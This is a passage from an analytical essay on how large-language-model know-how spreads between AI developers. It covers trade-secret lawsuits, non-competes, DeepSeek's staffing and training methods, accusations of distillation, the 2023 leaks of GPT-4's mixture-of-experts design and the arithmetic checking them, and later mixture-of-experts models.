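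The two people whom xAI did not accuse of taking anything therefore did not help its case, though they may have known as much about Grok's training as the two it accused of copying files.

Even stolen code is hard to find once it is inside a rival's system. In *XAI V. OpenAI*, a lawyer's analysis of the February ruling, Tishler (2026) explains that a competitor's use of a customer list or manufacturing process often shows in its behavior, but the origin of a method inside a language model is difficult to see from outside. She suggests looking for signs such as an unexpected jump in what the rival's model can do. Meta made such a jump in April 2026 after hiring from most of its main competitors, but new money, managers and data could explain it as well as the hiring could.

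Apple's case against OpenAI shows that a court can do much more when a dispute involves objects and files. Apple sued in July 2026 over hardware plans, alleging that a former engineer had downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving and that OpenAI's hardware chief had asked candidates to bring actual parts to interviews. OpenAI denies the allegations. At a hearing on 14 October the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple, and OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. It also agreed to have specialists copy 14 employees' devices for examination. The several hundred other people who moved from Apple to OpenAI can still use what they remember.

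Court records are therefore uneven evidence about staff moves. They reveal file copying fairly well, but they miss engineers who take with them the knowledge of how to keep a large training run going. The small number of proven thefts is a poor measure of how much know-how passes between developers.

### Rules on leaving

Companies in California mostly can't delay employees' moves to rivals, because state law makes non-compete agreements void. Since January 2024 employees have been able to sue over these agreements, even if they signed them in another state. Employers also had to tell staff that any existing non-compete clauses were void. Inventors in Michigan changed jobs less often after the state began to enforce non-competes, so California's rules probably make moves between AI developers more frequent. Trade secret suits are one of the few ways left for a company to resist a rival's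 recruiting.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain allows non-compete agreements if they are reasonable. The press reported in 2025 that DeepMind was paying some departing staff there not to join competitors for up to a year. It is unclear whether California's law would free such a person to start work in San Francisco, and a British court would not have to follow it.

A one-year waiting period is twice as long as the lead Cottier thought OpenAI could have kept by not publishing. An engineer who waited that long would arrive with a training recipe that rivals had probably read about or improved on. Skill in diagnosing a failing training run should stay useful for longer, at least until the chips and software change. A waiting period therefore protects a company's written secrets better than its know-how, and the company still loses the engineer's help on the day the wait begins.

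## DeepSeek: a developer with few staff from American laboratories

Meta caught up after hiring from most of its main rivals, but we can't know whether it would have done so without those recruits. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, is the closest example of a developer that did without them. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and hired mostly young researchers from Chinese universities. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as the best American models in DeepSeek's own tests. A month later it released R1, which it reported was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. These results suggest that a developer does not need engineers from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to build a leading model.

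### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the authors of five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that includes the institutions researchers have been attached to. Of the 223 people credited, they found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201:

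| Recorded career | Authors | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| Any American affiliation, past or present | 49 | 24% |
| American affiliation lasting one year | 31 | 15% |
| American affiliation lasting five years or more | 9 | 4% |

An American affiliation could be a year at a university, where a researcher would learn little about training a very large model. Most of the 65 American institutions in the study are universities. Google, with one author, is the only leading language model developer among them. By comparison, Anthropic's first paper on its own models had 22 authors, eight of whom had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

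The list of institutions also includes a children's hospital, a maker of fuel cells and a charity for toddlers, so OpenAlex has probably merged different people who share a name. According to its data, two of the 31 researchers who worked on all five papers moved to the United States and stayed there, which would be unusual for people central to a company in Hangzhou. The data also suggest that Liang moved back and forth between the two countries, but in a 2024 interview that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the journalists wrote that he had always kept a local background. Errors like these add foreign ties that never existed, so fewer than a quarter of the authors may have worked or studied in America.

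Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect and can hide links to American laboratories. OpenAlex does not record an internship that led to no publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish only part of their staff's work. Microsoft has long run a research laboratory in Beijing, and a student who trained there would probably count as having only Chinese affiliations. OpenAlex also does not record friendships or conversations at conferences, and nobody has a list of the calls between Hangzhou and California. Such contact can matter, since Collins's physicists learned much of what they needed through visits and telephone calls.

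Liang told his interviewers that nobody on the team behind V2, the model before V3, had come back from overseas. They were mostly new graduates of leading universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. This conflicts with Zegart and Johnston's data, in which eight of the 31 researchers on all five papers, including the one on V2, have American ties. Liang may have meant that he had recruited nobody from abroad, or the data may be wrong. Either way, there is no sign of a group that had trained large models at an American company.

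Zegart and Johnston dispute the idea that the team was inexperienced, noting that the median DeepSeek author had a slightly higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written, than the median author of a paper on OpenAI's o1. But the median OpenAI author had more citations, 338 against 249, and both of DeepSeek's figures are inflated because the data combines some researchers who share a name. Citations are also weak evidence of whether someone can keep a training run going.

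DeepSeek also drew that experience from High-Flyer, Liang's fund. In his first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), Liang said that many of the fund's original staff had worked on AI. High-Flyer also had 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, ten times as many as Meta had used for OPT-175B. So Liang started with money, computing power and people experienced in running AI programs on many chips. A new company without these could not expect to repeat his results just by hiring bright graduates.

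The pattern has lasted as DeepSeek has grown. In a June 2026 update, the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (54%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 80 (30%) had some American affiliation.

### From published scaling laws to V3

DeepSeek's researchers started from the public literature but did not fully trust it. In the abstract of their first paper, from January 2024, they wrote that earlier work on scaling laws had reached "varying conclusions", which cast "a dark cloud" over scaling. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules do disagree, so the researchers used published methods to run their own scaling experiments and work out the numbers again before settling on models of 7 and 67 billion parameters.

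They then trained larger models in steps. V2 and V3 are mixtures of experts, so their computation depends on the parameters used per token, not on the total:

| Model | Paper | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
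| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Training V3 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-3, and about a third more than Google used for PaLM in 2022. Each run also prepared DeepSeek for the next, so it could build up know-how by doing the work.

V3 combines other people's ideas with DeepSeek's own. The transformer and the mixture of experts came from published research, much of it by Google. While a model writes, it keeps a store of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, which takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek changed the model's attention to compress this store, a method it calls multi-head latent attention. In V2 this cut the store by 93% compared with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model.

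According to Liang, a young researcher summarised how attention methods were developing and thought of designing an alternative. The researcher knew the trend from papers, and DeepSeek then formed a team that took months to get the new method running.

V3 added a new way of sharing work among the experts. In a mixture of experts, a few sub-networks tend to receive most of the tokens while others sit idle. Developers had usually corrected this by adding a penalty to the loss, which can interfere with learning to predict text. V3's training software instead makes a busy expert slightly less likely to receive the next tokens and an idle one slightly more likely. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, an idea that Meta researchers had published that April.

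According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's engineers did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, half the length of the 16-bit format that had caused Meta so much trouble. They reported no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, whereas Meta's engineers had done so repeatedly with OPT-175B. Chips and software had improved in the three years between the two runs, and a company chooses what to report about its own work. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only engineers from an American laboratory could have supplied the know-how.

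This experience was expensive. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of recent models, puts the cost of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours at about $5.5 million, but that covers only the final run. Zegart and Johnston cite outside experts who estimate that DeepSeek's true computing costs were closer to half a billion dollars.

In July 2024, five months before V3, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computation as the leading foreign developers because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they made poorer use of data. In total, they needed four times the computation for the same result. This was one person's rough judgment, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own side's weakness. If he was right, Chinese developers still lacked much of the knowledge needed to train models efficiently, and DeepSeek closed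 much of the gap without hiring the people who had it.

DeepSeek could be an exception, because the interviewers counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models and outsiders pay most attention to the one that did best. However, DeepSeek overtook others that had recruited eagerly from overseas. This one success shows that a developer with money and chips can do without staff from American laboratories, but not how much sooner V3 would have come if Liang had hired ten people from OpenAI.

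### What the o1 charts gave away

R1 is a better test of what a published result can do for a rival, because the dates are close together. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the computation used to train the model by reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the computation o1 used to answer in the other. The horizontal scales were logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the computation by the same factor.

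GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the exam problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

Like the early scaling laws, the charts could convince a rival that spending more on this kind of training would pay off. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's chains of reasoning, and described the process as "highly data-efficient", which suggested that a rival might not need a vast collection of worked solutions.

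OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems it was trained on, how the training software rewarded it, or how much computation any point on the charts represented. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the chains of reasoning to train on. Outside researchers suggested several possible methods, some of which had the model search through many partial solutions.

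DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, describes the first version, R1-Zero. The engineers took V3 after pretraining and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code, and rewarded success and correct formatting. The model saw no worked solutions written by people.

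The rewards change the model through an algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024. Suppose the model attempts one problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average, so the software adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Each wrong attempt is 0.25 below the average, so similar reasoning becomes less likely. GRPO also rescales these differences. Over many problems, the model learns which ways of reasoning tend to work.

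R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out how the researchers fixed this:

1. They trained V3 on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, as before, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model produce many answers, kept the best, mixed them with ordinary text tasks to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
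4. They applied reinforcement learning again to tasks of all kinds, now also using a model of human preferences to score the answers.

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and the full model in January 2025. The announcement cannot have started the work from nothing in ten weeks. In July 2024, two months before o1, Liang had called mathematics and code natural testing grounds because a system could check its own answers and teach itself, much as in the board game Go. DeepSeek had already committed to both, and it also had the algorithm. All four core contributors to its June 2024 code model were also core contributors to R1, so the team was in place too.

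The o1 charts probably mostly affected how much DeepSeek was willing to spend. Its researchers already believed in the direction, and o1 showed them that the gains continued as computation grew. GPT-3 had a similar effect at DeepMind. The charts may have saved DeepSeek a few months, but no insider has given a figure. OpenAI's secrecy about the method protected it for about four months after the announcement. DeepSeek then published its own method, which ended OpenAI's protection against everyone else.

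### Learning from a rival's answers

This account assumes that DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mainly by the method it published. American developers have offered another explanation, that DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models, and DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

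OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using distillation to train R1's successor. In a passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI asserted that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. It based this on activity on accounts it linked to those employees. The quoted passages don't give the number of exchanges or connect any of them with R1 itself.

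Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with the company's model Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, two other Chinese companies. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through network addresses and details of the requests. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others asked it to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

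DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total that Anthropic reported. At 1,000 tokens each, a plausible assumed average, they would contain 150 million tokens. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 100,000 times as many, so the exchanges could not have been the source of most of what V3 learned. They could still have helped in later training, such as R1's, whose first stage used only a few thousand examples. Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's activity, so it is unclear whether it came before R1.

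In a revised version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training text, gathered from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but it denied including them on purpose. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had used distillation to create R1, and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. But every developer trains on external data, so using it is not the same as copying a rival's model.

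Everyone giving evidence has something at stake. Anthropic presented its findings partly as an argument for American limits on chip exports to China, and DeepSeek would lose credit for its research if the accusations were true. No independent investigator has published a check of either side's records. On the evidence available, DeepSeek's staff probably used American models' outputs at some point, but nobody has shown how much this contributed to R1.

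Copied answers could have improved the text that DeepSeek used in the last stages of training, but they could not have supplied the design of V3 or the skill to train it without a rollback. A chatbot's answers don't contain its learning rate, the layout of its experts or a fix for a failing training run. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so a rival could collect only its final answers and summaries.

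### Why Tencent and ByteDance still hired

After R1, any Chinese company could read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, but some still hired from American laboratories. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead research on its models. He was first author on the paper about Google's 2016 translation system. According to Sinica, Yao Shunyu, a researcher from OpenAI, joined Tencent in December 2025. He now leads its Hunyuan language model.

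Yao's career shows fairly well why papers can't replace hiring. Before joining OpenAI, he proposed ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. Tencent could have used it without hiring him. At OpenAI he worked on Operator and Deep Research, products in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer or the web. OpenAI has published much less about how it trained the models for these products. To learn this, Tencent could hire someone who had worked at OpenAI or spend time working it out.

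Tencent also had reason to hurry. In January 2026 its assistant Yuanbao ranked third among Chinese AI apps by weekly users, far behind ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek's app (Sun, 2026). Popularity is a loose measure of how good a model is, and a new chief scientist can't fix an app's marketing, but a company that far behind may pay heavily to save a few months. Being behind was not the only motive for hiring, since ByteDance had the most popular app and also hired from Google.

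Liang's estimate of the gap in computation suggests another reason. If a hypothetical company spent $1 billion a year on computation and its methods needed twice as much as a rival's, a recruit who closed a quarter of that gap would save it about $125 million a year. Few researchers could do that alone, but the possible saving is large enough to justify a high salary even if most such hires disappoint.

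Liang apparently thinks that companies can train such people themselves. A recording of his meeting with investors in 2026 circulated in China, and The Low Down translated parts of it, though Liang has not confirmed that it is genuine. In it he predicted that the shortage of AI talent would end within two or three years, as shortages of web developers and server engineers had, because "training people is fast". He was more concerned about the carefully prepared examples that developers use after pretraining. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started on these earlier, and that Chinese companies had been working on them seriously for only about half a year. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were now labelling data, he said, and more money would not speed up the work much. He expected Chinese companies to need about another year to largely solve the problem.

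## The 2023 leaks about GPT-4's architecture

Tencent and ByteDance hired from American laboratories partly because those laboratories had stopped publishing how they trained their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave a few general facts but "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Within four months, outsiders had published figures for most of what OpenAI had withheld.

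OpenAI was more open about scaling itself. Shortly after the training run began, its engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. They fitted the formula

L = aC^b + c

to results from much smaller models, where C is the training computation and c is the error that no amount of computation would remove. The small models had used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI's chart set GPT-4's computation to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much computation it had taken. Rivals therefore got a good reason to trust forecasts of a very large run, which is a matter of conviction, but almost none of the recipe.

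### From a podcast to a paywalled article

Analysts were writing about GPT-4's design before its release. In January, Patel (2023), who runs the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *The AI Brick Wall* that dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were close to the limit of what companies could afford. He estimated that training a dense model would cost about $300 million with 1 trillion parameters and about $30 billion with 10 trillion. He described the techniques he expected OpenAI to use instead only to paying subscribers. According to The Decoder, the news site Semafor reported in March, citing eight anonymous sources, that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters.

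The better-known leak came in June. On the 19th Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, hinted that GPT-4 combined several smaller models, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The next day George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 on the podcast Latent Space as an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the training software PyTorch, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same. He guessed that such information is "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud".

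SemiAnalysis published a fuller account on 10 July, based on information Patel and a colleague had gathered "from many sources". They again limited the details to subscribers. By the next day someone had posted the main figures on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

| Account | Date | Experts | Parameters in each | Total parameters |
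|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor | March 2023 | not given | not given | 1 trillion |
| Hotz | 20 June 2023 | 8 | 220 billion | 1.76 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | 10 July 2023 | 16 | about 111 billion | about 1.8 trillion |

Hotz and SemiAnalysis give nearly the same total number of parameters but different numbers of experts, and Semafor's total is little more than half of theirs. Hotz's number of experts may differ from SemiAnalysis's because he had heard a garbled version of the same facts. According to SemiAnalysis, each token passes through two experts, which together have 222 billion parameters, almost exactly Hotz's figure for a single expert. Hotz also claimed that GPT-4 carries out "16 inferences" for each answer, which matches the number of experts SemiAnalysis reported.

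None of the people who spoke publicly worked at OpenAI. In 2024, after Nvidia's chief executive showed a slide of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model labelled "GPT-MoE", Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the 2023 figures. The accounts may all have come from the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts, but the exact numbers are less certain.

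### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention operation comes first, and a feed-forward network then processes every token separately. In a dense model most of the parameters are in these feed-forward networks. A mixture of experts keeps the attention operation but replaces the single feed-forward network with several of the same shape, each with its own parameters. These are the experts. A small component called the router chooses among them for each token:

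1. The router multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by a table of its own parameters. This gives one score for each expert.
2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If expert i has score h_i, its share is e^(h_i) divided by the sum of e^(h_j) over all the experts.
3. It picks the experts with the largest shares, often one or two.
4. Only those experts process the token. The layer multiplies each one's output by its share and adds up the results.
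5. In the next layer, another router makes a new choice.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. Their shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. A router that picks two sends the token to the first two experts, and the output is 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's. The other two experts do not run, so they add no computation for that token.

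Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to choose what each expert specialises in. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues found that their experts came to specialise in particular kinds of grammar and meaning. Hotz's account does not fit this well, because he thought OpenAI had trained "the same model eight times" and added a trick to combine the results. Chintala had heard that each expert learned from different data. OpenAI may have done something unusual, but people probably simplified the description of the design as they passed it on.

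The savings bring new problems. Uneven use of the experts, which DeepSeek tackled in V3, gets worse by itself because the favoured experts learn faster and the router then chooses them even more often. Developers also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once. If a batch has 1,000 tokens for ten experts, an even split gives each expert 100, and a developer might allow 125 to leave some slack. Any further tokens sent to that expert skip it and pass to the next layer unchanged. The chips must also hold all the experts in memory, including idle ones.

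### The leaked numbers, worked through

*Leaked Details on GPT-4*, one of the posts that copied the July figures, adds that the attention operation has about 55 billion parameters, which every token uses. With 16 experts of 111 billion each, the total is

55 + 16 × 111 = 1,831 billion parameters.

A token uses the attention parameters and two experts:

55 + 2 × 111 = 277 billion parameters.

The 111 billion figure presumably counts one expert's parameters across all 120 layers. In the usual design each layer has its own set of experts, so a single expert in one layer would have about 0.9 billion parameters, and a token could use a different pair of experts in every layer. GPT-4 would then be one model with many interchangeable parts rather than 16 separate models.

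The formula C = 6ND gives the training computation if N counts only the parameters that a token uses. SemiAnalysis put the training text at 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats:

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.16 × 10^25 FLOP

The leaked figure for GPT-4's training computation is 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, about 68 times that of GPT-3. A dense model with all 1,831 billion parameters would have needed 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same text, or 6.6 times as much. The leaked figures are consistent with one another, but anyone who knew the formula could have worked out the computation from the other numbers. The leaked cost of $63 million also looks like a calculation. At 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, it comes to slightly more than $1 per chip-hour, a price that an analyst would be likely to assume.

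The copied post also has an obvious mistake. It gives 560 trillion operations to process one token, but at two operations per parameter the figure should be about 560 billion. A developer that relied on the copy without checking would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, argued that the leaked design's savings in answering users mattered more than its savings in training. To write one token, chips have to fetch from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. At two bytes per parameter and 33 tokens a second, fast enough for a quick reader, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would have to fetch about 67 terabytes a second. Patel and Wong calculated that eight of Nvidia's best chips at the time could serve a dense model of only about 300 billion parameters at that speed.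 The leaked design needs about 18 terabytes a second, because it fetches only 277 billion parameters per token. It still has to keep all 1.8 trillion in memory, which takes at least 46 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The leaked serving setup used 128 chips.

### What was public before June 2023

Mixture of experts dates from 1991, and Google had been applying it to language for years. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, added a layer of experts to an older kind of language model and published the formulas for choosing among the experts. Of their large models, the one that needed the least computation beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the text, using 6% as much computation. They said their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Noam Shazeer, the first author, joined OpenAI only in June 2026, after working at Character.ai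 and returning to Google.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) took the mixture-of-experts approach to a trillion parameters in a transformer. Shazeer and colleagues had suspected that a router needed to choose at least two experts to learn, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. They also reported that their 32-expert model failed to train in bfloat16, the number format that Meta's engineers later wished they had used for OPT-175B. When they switched only the router's arithmetic to a more precise 32-bit format, the model trained well and as fast as before. Google released the code and the trained models.

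In December 2021, *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) described a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters that did better overall than GPT-3 on 29 language tasks. Training it took a third of the energy GPT-3 had needed, and running it took half the computation. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) appeared the same month, and Meta had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters before it built OPT-175B. By September 2022 there was enough research on these models for a survey, *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022).

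Some people with this expertise had joined OpenAI. William Fedus and Barret Zoph, who worked on both *Switch Transformers* and *GLaM* at Google, are in the credits for GPT-4. OpenAI credited them with work on reinforcement learning and related data, which came after pretraining, so the credits do not show that they brought the design with them. Trevor Cai, who co-wrote DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, led the work on GPT-4's training speed.

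Outsiders could also guess the design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a preprint from the month of GPT-4's release, uses OpenAI's chart of predicted losses and the Kaplan rule to estimate that a dense GPT-4 would have about 17 trillion parameters. Such a model would have needed some 28 trillion tokens, about 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Partly for that reason, the preprint suggests a mixture of experts similar to the Switch Transformer. Its size estimate is about nine times the leaked one, but its guess about the design, made three months before Hotz spoke, was probably right.

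GPT-4's price and speed were a further clue to its architecture. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for a model that wrote at reading speed, which Patel and Wong considered impossible for a dense model of that size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* also uses price and speed to guess the sizes of models whose developers do not disclose them. These guesses are rough, since a company can sell below cost.

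### Proof that it worked

The idea of a mixture of experts was already public, but the leak was evidence that such a model could be the best in the world. Google's papers had compared these models with GPT-3 and with Google's own dense models, and in 2021 Fedus and colleagues still listed complexity, communication between chips and unstable training as reasons why few people used them. A manager choosing between a dense model and a mixture in early 2023 could reasonably have thought the mixture riskier, but after June had some reason to believe that the leading developer had used one successfully.

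People drew opposite conclusions about scaling from the same rumour. Hotz said that mixtures are "what you do when you're out of ideas" and thought that OpenAI had been unable to make a single model larger than 220 billion parameters. A forum commenter responding to Chintala's tweet concluded that there was more room for straightforward scaling than he had expected. He reasoned that a single dense 600-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule would have used much of the good text available, leaving little for a successor. He took the eight smaller experts as a sign that OpenAI had used less text and could still use more.

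His argument depended on the amount of training text, which Hotz had not given. Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis reported that it was 13 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 600-billion-parameter model would have needed 12 trillion, so on these figures OpenAI had used about as much text as in the case that worried him. The 13 trillion includes text that the model saw more than once, so his conclusion could still be right, but he would have had less reason to be confident in it if Hotz had given the figure.

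### How much of the recipe came out

The July figures gave rivals a fair outline of the model: 120 layers, 16 experts with two in use, the number of tokens, some of the sources of text, and how OpenAI divided the model among chips to answer users. According to *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, research had shown that 64 to 128 experts would give a lower loss, but OpenAI settled on 16 so that the model would train reliably and work well on varied tasks. This detail was closer to know-how and, if true, could have saved a rival a failed experiment.

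The leaked figures left out the learning rate, the number of tokens in each training step, and how OpenAI filtered its text. The copied post describes the router only as relatively simple. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's complete settings saved a developer following OpenAI about 8% of its computation. The GPT-4 leak contained fewer settings, and nobody at OpenAI had confirmed them, so it was probably less useful for copying the model.

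The leak may have misled some people. In *24th August 2023*, Willison (2023) described GPT-4 as rumoured to be several 220-billion-parameter models, "each with a different specialty", and pointed to a new project, airoboros, as the first open-source version of that pattern he had seen. Google's version, in which the experts are parts of each layer and share one router, had been free to download since 2021.

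### Mixtral, Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE

Three mixture-of-experts models appeared within about six months of SemiAnalysis's article, late enough for all three developers to have used the leak. xAI announced Grok-1 in November 2023 after what it called two months of training, so the run began around September. Mistral released its dense 7-billion-parameter model in September and described Mixtral, which has the same architecture but with eight experts in each layer, in January 2024. The same month, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, the design it later built on for V2 and V3.

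xAI had the least need of the leak. Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, is in the GPT-4 credits for optimisation and architecture. Kyle Kosic, another founder, had led OpenAI's work on keeping the GPT-4 run stable. They presumably knew how OpenAI had built GPT-4 and could have told their colleagues that a mixture worked without repeating any figures. Since OpenAI published their roles itself, the same document that hid the design told recruiters whom to ask about it.

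Mixtral looks more like a possible copy. It has eight experts, the number Hotz gave for GPT-4, and sends each token to two of them, as SemiAnalysis claimed GPT-4 did. But using two experts per token was already common, and Fedus and colleagues had used such a model as their baseline in 2021. Mistral also had a practical reason to use a mixture of experts, which could match the quality of a larger model at a lower running cost. According to the abstract of its paper, Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while using only 13 billion parameters per token.

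DeepSeek moved away from the leaked design. Its later models divide their parameters among more and smaller experts, so each token uses a much smaller share of the total:

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as leaked | 1,831 billion | 277 billion | 15% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |

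If DeepSeek had treated the leaked recipe as proven, it would have had less reason to try many small experts, an approach OpenAI had supposedly rejected.

If Hotz, Chintala and SemiAnalysis had all kept quiet, Mistral and DeepSeek would still have had Google's papers and code, GPT-4's price, and the guesses that people were already making from that price. They might have taken longer to commit to a mixture-of-experts design. A delay of a few weeks seems plausible, or perhaps two or three months if the rumour persuaded a sceptical manager. A delay of half a year is hard to defend, so the leak was probably not decisive for either company, though a first-hand account of why they chose the design could change that judgement.

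A rival could match GPT-4 without using a mixture of experts. At the end of 2024, Epoch AI considered Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, the best models with downloadable weights. Both were dense, and both scored better overall than the original GPT-4. Developers had had 21 months since GPT-4's release to improve their data and training, so this does not show that a dense model was as good a choice in 2023. But a company could have caught up this way without knowing about the leak.

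### Who already knew

Chintala's remark suggests that the people best placed to use the information may have had it before the public did. He worked at Meta, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and had apparently heard the same numbers as Hotz. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in Bing, so Parakhin had good reason to know the design. Patel and Wong claimed to have outlined it to their subscribers in January, two months before OpenAI released the model. In that article Patel mentioned that he knew, from work for venture capital investors, of 21 start-ups and 11 large companies training models big enough to match GPT-3, so he was hearing from many developers at once.

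If such information usually spreads this way, publishing a leak mostly helps those without contacts in the industry, such as independent programmers and companies far from San Francisco. In that case, large rivals would have lost little if Hotz had said nothing.

But one tweet is weak evidence for such a general claim. Chintala wrote only that he "might" have heard the same, and he was guessing about how the information moved. He helped to build PyTorch, which put him in touch with engineers at many companies, so he may have heard more than most people at Meta. Meta's later releases also suggest that hearing the rumour was not enough to change its plans. The company had trained a mixture of experts before OPT-175B, and at least one of its senior employees had heard that GPT-4 was one, yet it was still releasing dense models at the end of 2024.

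## Talks and investor documents

The 2023 accounts of GPT-4's design came from outsiders. Chief executives also talk about large models under their own names, to audiences, journalists and investors. Many are well placed to know the facts, but they usually have something to sell, so listeners at other companies have to decide how much to believe.

### Altman's session and the 100-trillion rumour

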